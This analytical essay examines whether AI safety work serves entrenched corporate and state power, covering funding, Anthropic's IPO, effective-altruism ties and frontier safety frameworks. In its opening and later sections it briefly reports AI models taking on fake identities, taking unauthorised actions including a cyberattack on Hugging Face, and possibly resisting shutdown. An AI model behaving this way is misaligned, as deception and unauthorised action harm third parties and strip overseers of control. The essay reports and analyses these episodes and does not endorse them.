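# Does AI Safety Work Serve Existing Power or Advance Equitable Technological Change?

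## What the critics claim and how the claim can be tested

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent severe harm from artificial intelligence, above all deliberate misuse and the loss of human control over advanced systems. AI ethics is a separate tradition of research and advocacy on harms such as discrimination, surveillance and unaccountable decisions, with close attention to who bears them. Both fields try to restrain a technology that a few companies and governments control. Critics of AI safety nevertheless argue that it protects existing power, meaning the control that large companies, their investors and donors, and a few states now have over AI. The critics' goal is equity, meaning a fair distribution of AI's benefits, harms and decision rights across groups and countries.

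The criticism comes from ethics researchers, venture capitalists, the left, libertarians, and lately people who share the fear of advanced AI. These critics do not all mean the same thing by it, and much of the evidence each side offers addresses a claim the other side did not make.

### The organisations and their quarrels

Some safety researchers work inside the companies that build AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Cognitive Oversight team under Samuel Marks and an alignment science team under Evan Hubinger. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals or follow the values its designers intend. Governments run institutes that test models. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that an Anthropic model had taken on several fake identities. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) lists this episode among that year's alarms. Among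 the non-profits, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) helped found the field, and the Center for AI Safety publishes a newsletter and organises public statements. Campaign groups press for laws or for a halt to development. Anthropic is the only disclosed donor to one of these groups, Public First Action.

AI ethics and AI safety have different origins. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, trace AI ethics to work on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory and the social study of science. The safety community took its problems from mid-twentieth-century control theory and its motive from existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The two communities had already been in tension for several years when the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published an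 open letter in March 2023 asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Researchers who study AI's social harms objected that the letter drew attention to speculative dangers and away from damage the industry was already doing.

Bristow and colleagues collected the complaints on both sides. Ethics researchers called the safety community a wealthy, homogeneous group with conflicts of interest, whose warnings distracted regulators and even helped AI companies recruit. Safety researchers replied that their opponents dismissed the risk of uncontrollable AI without an argument, and that fixing only present harms might achieve little if a catastrophe followed. The two sides disagreed about how likely AI is to escape control, and also about whose interests should come first. The safety agenda mostly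 prioritizes the interests of the greatest number of people, including future generations, while the ethics agenda prioritizes people who already carry the heaviest burdens. Bristow and colleagues also insist that the two camps are stereotypes and that many people belong to neither.

One of those people, the investor Marc Andreessen, warned that the regulation safety advocates wanted could create a government-approved cartel of AI vendors, protected from start-ups and open-source rivals (Fortune, 2023). He proposed building AI as fast as possible. The essay *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) suggested telling the camps apart by whether they spoke of safety, of ethics or integrity, or of security or economics. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) found that everyone professed to support "AI safety" but that each speaker meant something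 different by it.

The dispute reached the general public in September 2026. By then, models being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading developers had signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development. Then Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic and said that neither was acting responsibly. Others had left with similar warnings, but *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that this time senior colleagues still at the company agreed in public. One of them, Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning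 AI far beyond human ability. Another, Marks, wrote that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recorded a surge in public attention. Suspicion also rose, as Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of a trillion dollars or more while their chief executives asked for limits on their own products.

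The American debate over AI now has more camps than the 2023 dispute did. Gage's field guide *The AI Factions*, which she updates as positions shift, shows that they use the same words differently. "Safety" means preventing extinction to the safety faction, addressing bias and discrimination to AI ethics people, and protecting children to Donald Trump's MAGA base. The "Tech Right", which wants a single national framework in place of state AI laws, associates the word with regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves the industry it is meant to restrain. Gage also describes a newer faction, the AI populists, who care less about what AI is than about who has power. They campaign to halt data centre construction, partly as leverage for larger demands about wealth and control. To them "accountability" means antitrust cases and subpoenas, while to the safety faction it means model evaluations.

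The factions are also divided internally. MIRI and its allies want to shut down the development of frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Anthropic and Coefficient Giving, a large funder of safety work, oppose this. Building unions want the construction jobs that data centres bring. Gage judges that the safety, ethics and populist camps all lack power in the present White House. That complicates the view that the government favours safety advocates, though it is little evidence of their standing with companies or other states.

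### How much harm counts as a safety problem

Critics who say that AI safety ignores discrimination are making a claim about what the field includes. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) addresses what it should include. The paper defends a broad definition, the Safety Conception, under which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Work on biased hiring software counts, and so does work on a rogue superintelligence. Many safety researchers would probably agree with this definition if asked, but the paper finds narrower conceptions in use in practice. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field to large-scale disasters from future systems. The Engineering Conception includes only projects that use the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely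 each one is.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge each definition by whether it explains why the field's standard projects belong together and whether it helps to reduce harm. They argue that the Catastrophic Conception does badly on the first standard, because most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models and applies to small harms as readily as to large ones. For example, a language model's hate speech and its bomb-making instructions both come from the text it learned from. On the second standard, they object that the definition leads to gatekeeping. When two teams run similar experiments, only the team that presents its results as lessons about future systems gets the "safety" label and the attention from funders and legislators that comes with it. They want conferences to cover ethics and safety together and companies to stop running separate teams for them.

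Harding and Kirk-Giannini respond to the worry that a broad field would neglect catastrophe by arguing that work on catastrophe would lose only its automatic priority and would continue wherever it reduced more harm than the alternatives. This part of their argument is weaker than the rest. They compare a community that, by stipulation, ranks every project by the harm it can be expected to prevent with communities that rank projects differently, so the first does best almost by definition. No actual field knows its expected results that well. A specialised field might do better on rare disasters than a general one that must weigh them against daily harms, for which there are far better data.

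Even the broad definition of AI safety has limits that matter for the critics' claims. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count research on the private concentration of power as safety research because such concentration can do harm. But they place questions of power and legitimacy as such largely outside the field, along with work whose main aim is justice for people whom AI has harmed. Safety and ethics teams could therefore merge and still leave aside the question of who is entitled to own and direct AI systems. The critics mostly mean the narrower field concerned with misuse and loss of control, so that is the field to test their claims against.

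### Three different charges

Some critics claim that safety advocates, or the companies behind them, intend to protect the powerful. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, quotes the venture capitalist Roger McNamee as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were in "panic mode" over cheaper competitors and were looking for a way to get the government to ban open-source products in the name of safety. Other commentators say that the companies talk of extinction to advertise how capable their products are, or to keep plagiarism and water use out of the news.

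Only evidence about motives can settle this, namely what people believed before they had anything to gain and what they gave up for those beliefs. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) offers such evidence. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, over half saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. (Such figures depend on the wording of the question. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical answer was 5 percent for extinction or similarly severe outcomes and 10 percent when the question mentioned losing control.) Amodei was debating the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

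Safety organisations also criticise the companies they supposedly serve. The day before Anthropic's share sale in November 2026, the Center for AI Safety led a public statement on the risks the company was taking. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports more than 1,000 signatories.

The charge of intent fails as an account of why the field exists or why most people join it. A weaker version survives, because a belief that Amodei held sincerely in 2013 does not explain which policies he prefers in 2026. Legum found his proposals relatively toothless and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was restraining its own development. Altman's conduct is just as hard to interpret. On September 11 he called off OpenAI's share sale for the year and cited safety, but Nolan had reported two days earlier that the sale was already slipping towards 2027.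 Lobbying records, and any gap between what a company asks for in public and in private, would be better evidence than either man's biography.

A second group of critics focuses on the effects of AI safety work rather than the motives behind it. Matthew Petti, in Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), thinks the fear of superintelligence is sincere, even "almost religious", but says it is pushing AI into the hands of an unaccountable monopoly. He adopts the philosopher Émile Torres's view that the companies and their most alarmed critics share one set of futurist assumptions. Andreessen's cartel warning also concerns effects, since a cartel can form without anyone planning it. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, makes a related complaint that effective altruism, a philosophical movement with a large following in AI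 safety, is too closely tied to the AI companies and too willing to let AI inherit the future.

Alexander's survey cannot refute Petti's claim, because a sincere person can help build a monopoly. Petti needs evidence of how particular rules, grants and tests affected prices, market shares and legal duties, compared with a fair estimate of what would have happened without them. His main example, *AI 2027*, does not provide this. It is a pair of scenarios by well-known safety writers, and in the hopeful one the US government brings every AI laboratory under presidential control. The scenario shows what some people in the field would accept as a good outcome, but no one has enacted it.

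The mildest charge is that safety work leaves the distribution of power unchanged. A model can pass every test for dangerous behaviour while the same few firms own it, set its rules and keep the profits. This charge is close to the AI populists' view and fits the outer boundary that Harding and Kirk-Giannini draw around the field. It is easy to prove but weak by itself, since few people fault food inspectors for leaving the ownership of restaurants alone. It becomes more serious if safety work took money, attention or legislative time from a programme that would have changed ownership or decision rights, or if concentrated control is itself one of the dangers. Critics therefore need evidence of what safety work displaced, and safety researchers dispute that it displaced much. The same law cannot both strengthen the largest companies and leave their power unchanged, so critics must choose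 between the second and third charges in each case.

### Four questions for a piece of safety work

"AI safety" covers too many activities for a single verdict. A law, a grant, a published test or a company's internal rule can each go a different way. Four questions make the charges of effect and of omission concrete enough to check:

- Who gains the right to decide? Someone must set the standard, apply it and be able to stop a release.
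- Who gains money? This includes fees and contracts, and also the sales a company keeps because a rival could not afford to comply.
- Who is freed from accountability? A certificate or a voluntary promise can replace a duty that a court or regulator would otherwise enforce.
- What would have happened without the work? The alternative might have been no rule at all, a weaker rule or a better one.

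Suppose a country requires every frontier model to pass a safety test before release, and the developer pays a private evaluator to run the test.

Who has the right to decide depends on who chooses the evaluator and who sets the test, details that a press release would probably leave out. If a public agency assigns the evaluator and sets the pass mark, the state gains the power to delay products, which only companies had before. If the developer picks the evaluator and helps to write the test, it keeps most of that power and gains official approval. In both cases, the people the model will affect gain no say unless the law gives them one.

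The evaluator earns fees from the companies it evaluates, so it has a reason not to fail its best customers. A $2 million fee would cost a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue 0.02 percent of that revenue, but it would cost a start-up with $10 million 20 percent. A fee that rose with revenue would remove most of that gap.

Accountability depends on the legal effect of passing an evaluation. If the law treats a pass as a defence, someone injured by the model may lose a claim they would otherwise have won. If a pass leaves liability unchanged and the evaluator must publish its findings, the injured person has better evidence than before.

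The answer to the last question can reverse the answers to the others. If companies would otherwise have released their models untested, even a compromised evaluator may catch something. If they would have run the same tests voluntarily, the law adds only the disclosures it requires and the releases it forbids. If the legislature was about to create a public inspectorate with its own staff and budget, but dropped the plan because the industry offered this scheme instead, the test protected existing power, even if the people who ran it were honest.

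## Who pays for safety work, who does it and what they believe

An evaluator that depends on fees from the companies it tests has a reason to go easy on them. Critics suspect that funders influence the whole field in a similar but less direct way. A donor or company funds an organisation, the organisation chooses whom to hire and what to study, and its staff write the reports and briefings that reach legislators. The resulting advice can suit the funder even if everyone involved acts in good faith. But donors may care little about a company's profits, staff may ignore their donors' wishes, and legislators may ignore the staff's advice.

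### Donors, governments and companies

Private donors built the field. Campos and Schiff recount in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that a small group of donors supported MIRI in the 2000s. Larger donations began in 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute. In 2016 the foundation Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025) started a programme on AI risk. It quickly became the field's main grant-maker and had given $330 million by 2023. The money paid for conferences, fellowships and the training of young researchers, kept MIRI running and helped start new organisations.

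Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* puts Coefficient's funding for groups working on advanced AI at more than $205 million since January 2024. The magazine discloses that Coefficient is its own main funder. For a few months in 2022, the field had another large funder, the FTX Future Fund of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. It gave AI safety an estimated $32 million before his exchange collapsed that November, and some recipients had to return their grants.

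Governments began funding safety work later, and some observers say their money overtook philanthropy around 2023. A public tally of individually documented grants from 2005 to mid-2026 appears to support this. It lists $159 million for the UK's AI Security Institute, $74 million from the British research agency ARIA, $36.5 million from Canada and roughly $20 million each from Australia and the US National Science Foundation. These five entries total about $309 million, out of $764 million from all sources over the whole period.

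It is uncertain whether governments have overtaken philanthropy as a whole, because the tally leaves out donors' overall totals to avoid counting the same dollar twice. For 2024 to mid-2026, it includes $335 million from all funders, with governments the dominant source. Coefficient's $205 million covers a shorter period but equals more than half of that sum, so the tally probably misses a good part of what Coefficient gave. Governments do now fund safety work on the same scale as the largest private donor.

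Neither set of figures includes the salaries and computing power that AI companies give their own safety teams. This support can be very large, but a company can withdraw it. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power over four years to its new Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Both of the team's leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Venture investors have put about $268 million more into safety start-ups, and they expect a return.

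### How money selects people and topics

Most newcomers enter the field through training programmes. Applications to MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years, and according to Transformer the programme is now almost as hard to get into as Harvard. A small group of donors with ties to effective altruism pays for MATS and similar courses. Employers then rely heavily on personal connections when hiring. Alex Altair, who was recruiting for a small research team, told Transformer that it was much easier to hire someone he already knew than to vet a stranger.

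METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has close ties to AI companies and to funders of safety work. Its founder and several of its researchers came from the companies whose models it tests. Others came from Coefficient, from the donor-advice group Longview Philanthropy and from 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists. METR began inside the Alignment Research Center. That centre's founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and by late 2025 was head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. People in the field told Transformer that colleagues generally handle such conflicts in good faith, and a speciality with few experts will always have some conflicts. Even so, an outsider who wants a second opinion on a METR evaluation may struggle to find a qualified person with no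 connection to METR's staff or funders.

Pi (2025), in *Be Aware the Perils of Solutionism in AI Safety*, adds that many evaluators share funders with the policy institutes that recommend evaluation as the main way to govern AI. A legislator who hears the same advice from an evaluator and an institute may mistake it for two independent opinions. Pi also argues that company money leads researchers to study how to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly every mental task, and to neglect whether anyone should build it. Her commentary gives examples but no count, so it shows that evaluators and institutes share funders but not how common this is across the field.

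The evidence about companies' control over what their own staff publish is better. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff went through papers before release. Most comments from outside the research team were about appearances, and researchers stopped proposing projects they did not expect to pass review. A former researcher there said that claims about how good AI would be faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. These are anonymous accounts from a single company, but they directly describe an employer deciding which findings outsiders could read.

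Companies also influence what safety researchers study by setting an example. One of the busiest areas of safety research is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a model as it computes. Only about $1 million in the tally of grants is listed for interpretability, so philanthropy can hardly explain its popularity. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grant-makers around them.

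*Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, is the most systematic attempt to describe the AI safety community. According to the abstract at Princeton CITP, the university centre where they worked, they studied how this community forms and sustains itself by examining web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups, interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the far future, had merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

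The four activities reinforce one another. A forecast that AGI will arrive within a few years gives a student on a forum a reason to change careers, a career adviser directs the student to a safety organisation, and the organisation's papers inform the next forecast. Prizes bring in outsiders, who have to work on the problem as the organisers framed it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography that found close networks, shared jargon, heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a danger of intellectual monoculture.

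Ahmed described what prompted the work in an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. She had watched the community for years, and in 2022 she wanted to know how Bankman-Fried's money would affect it. Some recipients were computer science professors who used an FTX grant to buy out a semester's teaching and gave little thought to the donor's aims. She and her colleagues also found forum posts that advised people not to mention a project's link to effective altruism, whereas tobacco-funded research comes with disclosures.

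The study is good evidence that a distinct community exists and reproduces itself. It is not evidence that AI safety is more insular than other fields, because Ahmed and colleagues deliberately excluded other communities, including AI ethics. Economists and climate scientists also have their own networks, jargon and favourite funders. The paper itself appeared in a special issue on AI and power whose contributors took part in reviewing one another's work, a practice that would look insular among safety researchers.

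The last link, from the field's staff to policymakers, is the hardest to document. Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society, an editor of that special issue, told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist non-profits spent $10 million a year on Congressional fellowships. (Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority.) He asked which other views of AI might have reached Congress if the money had been spread more widely. Election spending is a separate way to influence policy.

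Access has not always produced results. In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, Frazier (2024) saw the community's influence in the AI roadmap that a group of US senators published that year, which included a section on safeguarding against risks. Yet the roadmap made headlines for its emphasis on innovation, and Frazier judged that neither the 2023 pause letter nor regulation had changed the companies' long-term plans. Critics can read this limited effect as a sign that the advice suited the companies, but it is equally what one would expect if safety advocates had asked for burdensome rules and lost.

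### Fortunes that rise with Anthropic

Until recently the field depended on donors who had made their money elsewhere, Bankman-Fried in cryptocurrency and Coefficient's principal donor, Dustin Moskovitz, at Facebook. That is changing now that Anthropic has gone public. The company began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, in what Associated Press' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company* (2026) called the biggest public stock offering ever. The sale raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The offering price was $83 a share. Trading opened at $111.50, according to Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026), and the price soon settled around $97, according to Tangermann's *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (2026).

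Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their shares. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) values the promise at $112 billion at the offering price, which implies that they hold $140 billion together and would keep $28 billion. Anthropic also plans to put 5 percent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the same valuation, into a public benefit fund. It matches employees' donations at up to three to one, and Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the cost was large enough to appear in the financial figures it gave prospective investors.

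All of this giving depends on the share price. A one-dollar fall cuts the founders' pledge by about $1.35 billion, more than six times what Coefficient is known to have given to AI work since January 2024. The pledges are also "voluntary, revocable", as the title of Canelakes (2026) describes them. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and Pollard found non-profits unsure which causes these employees will choose. Candidates include AI safety, global health and animal welfare. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, however, the former effective altruist Émile Torres (2026) describes Anthropic as basically an effective altruist organisation and predicts that the listing will bring the movement billions of dollars.

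Effective altruism's ties to Anthropic go back to the company's early funding. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that three of the movement's largest funders were early investors in the company: Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. It also says that, as of 2025, the chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism was a member of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can in theory exercise significant control over Anthropic. Dario Amodei now denies any link to the movement, although eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes him as a key figure in its early days. The size of a donor's conflict of interest depends on how much of their present wealth is in Anthropic shares, which cannot be inferred from an early investment alone.

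An imaginary foundation has $1 billion in ordinary investments and owns 0.1 percent of an AI developer. It is considering a $2 million grant to a group that campaigns for a legal limit on new models. The limit would cut the developer's value by 10 percent, and the grant would make the limit one percentage point more likely to become law.

| | Developer worth $5 billion | Developer worth $1.5 trillion |
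|---|---|---|
| Foundation's stake | $5 million | $1.5 billion |
| Stake as a share of its assets | 0.5% | 60% |
| Loss if the limit becomes law | $500,000 | $150 million |
| Expected loss from making the grant | $5,000 | $1.5 million |

The foundation can ignore its stake at the lower valuation, but at the higher one the grant effectively costs $3.5 million, even though neither the campaign nor the foundation's opinion of it has changed. Even a selfless board that intends to give away every dollar has a reason to prefer milder campaigns, because it would lose $1.5 million in expected future grants, perhaps for malaria nets. Selling the stake early would have avoided the problem, but the foundation would have given up most of the money.

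Individuals face the same pressure when they move from a funder to a company. Joe Carlsmith, a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy who had written widely on AI risk, announced his move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He promised to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or see its shares lose value. The promise is sensible, but outsiders can't check whether he has kept it, and he conceded "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". A reader asked why he would accept shares at all, arguing that if part of his job was to evaluate Claude's character, he should not stand to lose a fortune by finding that further training was unsafe.

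### Is the community seeking power for itself?

Richard Ngo made a broader argument that would hold even if nobody in the field owned shares. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), he called the safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that significantly increase its power. It raises large sums, seeks influence inside governments and companies, and tries to control how AI systems acquire their values. It also favours people who share its worries for jobs and grants, argues for keeping research and model weights private, and recruits students, some still in high school. Ngo, who was then working at OpenAI, did not accuse anyone of selfishness, and he accepted that nobody achieves much without some power. He thought the safety community sought more power than other advocacy groups because its members judge actions by their results,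 expect the rest of the world to act too late, and concentrate on persuading elites.

Outsiders cannot see motives, so they judge a proposal by who would gain power from it. Ngo considers this a reasonable defence because people often invent good reasons for serving their own interests. He expected the backlash to grow, since advocates who believe it is their job to ensure a good outcome respond to resistance by seeking more control, which provokes more resistance.

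The backlash has come. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describes the Trump administration's attacks on the movement for promoting "doom". Critics of the administration call these attacks a distraction from the public's own worries about AI. A later reviewer of Ngo's post disputed his explanation for the backlash, arguing that American politics polarises any issue that becomes prominent, so more cooperative behaviour would have made little difference.

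Ngo's comparison with other advocacy groups is an impression unsupported by figures. Environmental organisations and trade unions also raise money, lobby and recruit young people. AI safety advocates differ in wanting to decide what values AI systems have and who may see how they work. They can gain power without the companies gaining it too. A public inspector who can block a release, for example, takes power away from the developer. But when advocates pursue their aims by founding or joining a developer, their power and the company's merge. Ngo notes that safety advocates helped found three of the leading developers.

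Williams published his complaint about effective altruism on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. He wants "humanists" to take over the leadership of efforts to stop the industry. He makes one claim about the movement's interests and another about its beliefs, and each needs its own evidence. The investments and job moves above support the claim about interests. His claim that the movement is too open to handing the future to AI does not depend on whether effective altruists own shares, and it has support within the safety field. Hendrycks argued in the same magazine that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with happy AIs.

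The movement's influence on the field may be declining, however. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* reports that many people heavily involved in AI safety now regard effective altruism as a legacy movement that will fade away. If they are right, criticisms of the movement will apply to less of the field each year, but the financial ties to Anthropic will remain.

### The argument from ancestry

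Torres and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, argue that the companies building AI and the warnings about it have the same intellectual origins. Torres told Hendrix that the profit motive explains why Google, Microsoft and Amazon invested in AI laboratories, but not why anyone founded laboratories to build AGI in the first place. Gebru and Torres attribute that to a family of futurist ideologies they call TESCREAL, an acronym that covers transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, among others. On this account, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg founded DeepMind because they had absorbed the idea that superintelligence would bring either utopia or extinction, and AI safety grew out of the same circles.

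Campos and Schiff confirm parts of this history. MIRI began in 2000 with the aim of speeding up AGI and turned to its dangers only in 2005. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, introduced Hassabis and Legg to MIRI's lead donor, Peter Thiel, who became DeepMind's first investor.

In this literature, an "existential catastrophe" can include any future in which humanity fails to become something greater, and "humanity" can include the post-human species that replaces ours. Torres also concludes that preventing existential catastrophe, so defined, means bringing about one particular future. Torres describes this as a kind of tyranny, in which a small group of mostly white men at elite institutions designed that future for everybody else.

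The origin of an idea does not settle whether it is true. Experiments can show whether an AI agent will resist being shut down, no matter who first asked. Someone who simply does not want everyone to die can accept the warning about AI and reject the utopian vision. Torres also concedes that many people at these companies reject the futurist visions or have never heard of them. Knowing where an idea came from still helps identify assumptions that need checking, such as a definition of catastrophe that counts an ordinary human future as a failure.

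AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions, uses similar material to make a stronger argument, that longtermism and effective altruism receive outsized resources because they fit Silicon Valley's ambitions and politics. This could be true even if the ideas are sound, since rich donors could make one sound idea prominent and leave an equally sound but less flattering one without money. Testing the argument would require comparing grants for ideas with similar evidence behind them, which is difficult when the harms have not happened yet.

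### Leaving or staying

Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, two months before his shares were due to vest. He had worked on pretraining, the main stage of building a model. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) says that Coxon had feared AGI long before he joined OpenAI or Anthropic and that allies helped publicise his exit. He disputes the popular account, in which a programmer re-examined his work and became alarmed. If Goertzel is right, the case still counts against the idea that company staff talk about extinction to sell products, since Coxon held the belief before he joined and gave up shares for it.

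By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

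The case for staying is that insiders see dangerous systems first and can object before a release. Carlsmith thought working at Anthropic might be the best way he could help. Effective altruists have long made a similar argument for funding AI companies, that it gives the funder influence. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Campos and Schiff report both sides of the dispute that followed. Critics said the grant sped up a dangerous company. Defenders answered that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, so the grant's main effect was to give Open Philanthropy a say in how the company treated safety.

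OpenAI's later history is discouraging for the defenders. In November 2023 its board, which included two people with ties to effective altruism, dismissed Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. The Superalignment team lasted only six months longer. Anthropic is a somewhat better example, because senior researchers agreed with Coxon in public and kept their jobs, but this doesn't show that they could stop a release. If only the most worried employees followed Bengio's advice, the companies would lose their internal critics. A departure puts more pressure on a company when the person is hard to replace, or when it reveals information that regulators can use.

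Safety groups do not always agree with their funders. MIRI took grants from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and now campaigns to shut down frontier development, which Coefficient opposes. Tallinn invested early in Anthropic and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which asked every laboratory to pause. A donor who only wanted to protect an AI investment would not have chosen these groups. But these cases are prominent exceptions, and they do not show how many similar proposals failed to find a funder.

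Companies have funded AI ethics work as well. Facebook gave $7.5 million in 2019 to start an institute for ethics in AI at the Technical University of Munich. Gebru co-led an ethics team at Google until December 2020, when she left in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, a technology Google was building. She says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned. Her time there supports both sides of the argument about insiders, because she did critical work on a company's payroll, but her job ended when managers objected to the paper.

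## Which harms count as safety problems

When AI companies write a frontier safety framework, they make a much broader choice about which harms matter than Google's managers did when they objected to a single paper by Gebru. A framework is a set of published rules linking a model's dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compared the first three, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three covered similar dangers, including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves or carry out AI research on their own. A later edition counted twelve frameworks.

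### From a company's list to a researcher's topic

Frameworks set thresholds. The developer names a capability, such as helping an untrained person make a biological weapon, and promises extra safeguards if a model acquires it. Someone then has to build a test for that capability, which gives researchers a score to improve and gives funders and conference reviewers a familiar kind of result to reward. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that legislation already uses the frameworks as a source and point of reference.

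Finding a harm that is not on the list triggers none of these steps. Suppose a developer's staff find that a new model ranks job applicants lower when their names suggest they are Black. The staff may fix the problem, and an employer who uses the model may be breaking discrimination law, but under most frameworks the finding does not delay the release. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, report that most frameworks contain no trigger for racial or other discriminatory harm. They also object that companies design these rules internally, without consulting the communities their products affect.

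A practical problem partly explains the omission. A threshold suits an ability that models don't yet have but may gain. Models already show some bias, so a strict threshold for bias would apply to all of them at once. A fixed limit on bias that the developer checks before every release would work better, and a company could write one into its framework.

Silva and Oduro name two exceptions, the chip maker NVIDIA and the Canadian developer Cohere. They write that NVIDIA's framework requires an independent ethics committee to review "unlawful discrimination at scale". NVIDIA's own document is less strict. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) lists discrimination among four hazards that frontier models may present, but the committee reviews a model because of its overall risk class, which depends on its intended use, capabilities and autonomy. A finding of discrimination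 does not change that class. According to the document, NVIDIA had no frontier models in development.

NVIDIA's method of scoring hazards may also work against discrimination. Each hazard gets between 1 and 64 points, according to the formula

frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability).

The formula gives a permanent harm 4 points for combined duration and speed if it happens instantly, but 2.5 if it builds up gradually. Discrimination usually builds up over thousands of small decisions. Faults that are hard to detect get extra points, which would offset some of the difference, but the formula doesn't measure how many people are harmed or who they are.

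Cohere's framework covers harm in ordinary, non-malicious use, including discriminatory outcomes. The company says it concentrates on "real-world risks" and the needs of its business customers (Cohere, 2025). A bank or employer that buys a model can be sued for discrimination, so Cohere has a commercial reason to cover discrimination in its framework.

Regulators can also widen the list. METR (2025) wrote a sample framework based on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, in which the developer reviews the concentration of power as well as risks to fundamental rights, economic security and freedom of expression. Reviewing a risk is a weaker commitment than holding back a model because of it, but the sample shows that the narrow scope of most frameworks is a choice.

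### What the research covers

Silva and Oduro wanted to know whether published research follows the same boundary. They collected the papers that ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025. After dropping 54 without a usable abstract, they had 69,290.

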